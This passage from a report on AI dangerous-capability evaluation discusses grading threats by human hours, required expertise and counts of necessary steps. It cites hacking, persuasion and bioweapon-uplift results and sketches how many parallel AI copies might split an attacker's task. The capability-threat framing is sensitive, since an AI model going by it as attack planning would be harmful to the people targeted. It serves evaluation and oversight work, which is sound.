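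Splitting a task among copies doesn't work when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in "The Last Ones". More copies also can't shorten waits, such as the time cells take to grow. They may even hinder each other if the first failed attempt alerts every other target.

The results also have to be quick to check. If the 1,000 copies each write a research plan and an expert needs 10 minutes to judge one, judging them all takes 167 hours, almost as long as the original 200-hour job.

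Many projects can be only partly split into separate tasks. If 40 of the 200 hours form one unbroken task, the evaluator should grade the threat at 40 hours. On the curve with a slope of 0.41, a system with a 2-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task about 15% of the time. The evaluator should also record how many other parts there are, because that determines how much computing the attacker has to buy.

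### Tasks that no person has completed

No one can measure how long an unsolved mathematics problem takes people to solve, and the hours already spent on it give only a lower limit. If 20 mathematicians each worked on a problem for 100 hours without success, the share of such people who could solve it in that time might still be anywhere from zero to 14%. One expert could reasonably guess that a solution would take 500 hours and another 50,000, a difference of 6.6 doublings.

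Even after an AI solves the problem, the human time remains unknown, because once the solution is public nobody can measure how long people would have needed to find it. The evaluator also has to establish that the solution is correct. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Specialists have to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, which can take months. Until they finish, the evaluator should count the success as provisional.

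The same difficulty arises in more ordinary work when the pass mark is higher than anyone has achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. If a rung required matching the AI, we would not know whether any amount of human time was enough, even though each conversation lasts only minutes.

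People may also disagree about whether a task has a human time. In Anthropic's June exercise, the graders thought the crop plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, seven of nine participants given the same assignment said they could not have completed it without the model. Both judgements may be right, since the graders estimated how long the plans would take to produce and the participants judged their own abilities.

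Evaluators can't rank such tasks by AI difficulty either until some system solves them, but they can put them in a separate category and report each verified success as it happens.

### Grading by expertise

An evaluator can also describe a task by who can do it. The UK's AI Security Institute sorts its hacking challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

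These levels fit threats in which AI replaces a scarce specialist. Anthropic words its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons similarly. The lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, and the higher covers models that replace world-leading specialists.

However, nobody knows how far apart the levels are, so an evaluator can't use a doubling time to predict when AI will get from practitioner to expert. Experts may also disagree about where a model belongs. Anthropic asks them to rate a model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a few experts could provide. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, which means comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0.

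The institute therefore has good reason to use hours as well. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows the institute's 80% time horizons for hacking, on an axis from 6 minutes to 4 days. An evaluator can use the levels to say whose skills a model might replace and the hours to say how fast the models are improving.

### Counting the necessary steps

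Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and paying. The task's length is still eight even if an agent needs 50 actions because it keeps making mistakes.

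The HORIZON benchmark makes tasks longer in a controlled way, by inserting steps that can't be skipped or by combining several separate tasks. For combined tasks, it also counts the extra actions needed to switch between the parts and check that one hasn't disturbed another. An agent that had to coordinate many copies would also need such extra actions.

Counting a task's steps is less arbitrary than measuring how long it takes a person. Watching a two-hour video, for example, takes a person two hours but may be a single step. Counting steps also suits long chains of actions, where a small chance of error at each step adds up.

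Counting steps doesn't solve the problem of short but dangerous tasks. Answering a virology question takes one step, and the conversations in the first persuasion experiment had a median of six exchanges. For a task nobody has completed, the smallest number of steps is usually unknown too.

A step also means different things in different fields. Wang and colleagues note that an agent controlling a robot may fail completely when it must take three steps in a row, while web agents can remain reliable at similar lengths. The choice between human time and agent steps can matter a lot, as in the two versions of OSWorld. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a person about 48 times as long as in the original, an increase of 5.6 doublings, but agents' actions rose only from about 30 to 318 per task, or 3.4 doublings. These counts include wasted actions, so the number of necessary steps may have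 grown by a different amount.

### A grid of hours and expertise

Expertise works better as a second axis than as a replacement for hours. The grid below places five tasks on both axes. The time for the virology question is a rough guess at how long a specialist who knows the answer would take. The time for the crop plan is the graders' average of 72.5 working days, converted to hours at eight hours a day.

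| Expertise required | Under an hour | Over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer skills | – | Typical *OSWORLD 2.0* task (1.6 hours) |
| Professional skill | Persuasive conversation (14 minutes) | "The Last Ones" (20 hours) |
| Rare specialist knowledge | Virology question (minutes) | Crop-protection plan (580 hours) |

An evaluator who watched only for tasks of 8 hours or more would miss three of the five. Models already outperform the experts tested on two of those three, the conversation and the virology question.

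Results from a single model show why task length alone isn't enough to grade capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average, but fully completed only 20.6% of the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks in its best configuration. The people who designed most of the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks had learned the software from tutorials and documentation, so the work rarely requires scarce knowledge. The model did better on short tasks that required rare expertise than on long tasks that required ordinary skills.

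The evaluator places each threat on the grid by its longest unbroken part and the rarest knowledge it requires, then sets a warning within that row. Each row needs its own time horizon and doubling time, because a system may advance quickly in one row and slowly in another. A pass in the top row is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do in the bottom row.

The extra axis also multiplies the number of tasks. Six cells of 46 tasks each, the number needed earlier to distinguish rungs three doublings apart, would take 276 tasks, more than METR's whole suite. Most evaluators can fill only the cells that contain a threat they are worried about, plus one easier cell in the same row to give a warning. If a threat is already in the left-hand column, the easier tasks may have to differ in something other than length, such as how much of the necessary knowledge the instructions supply.
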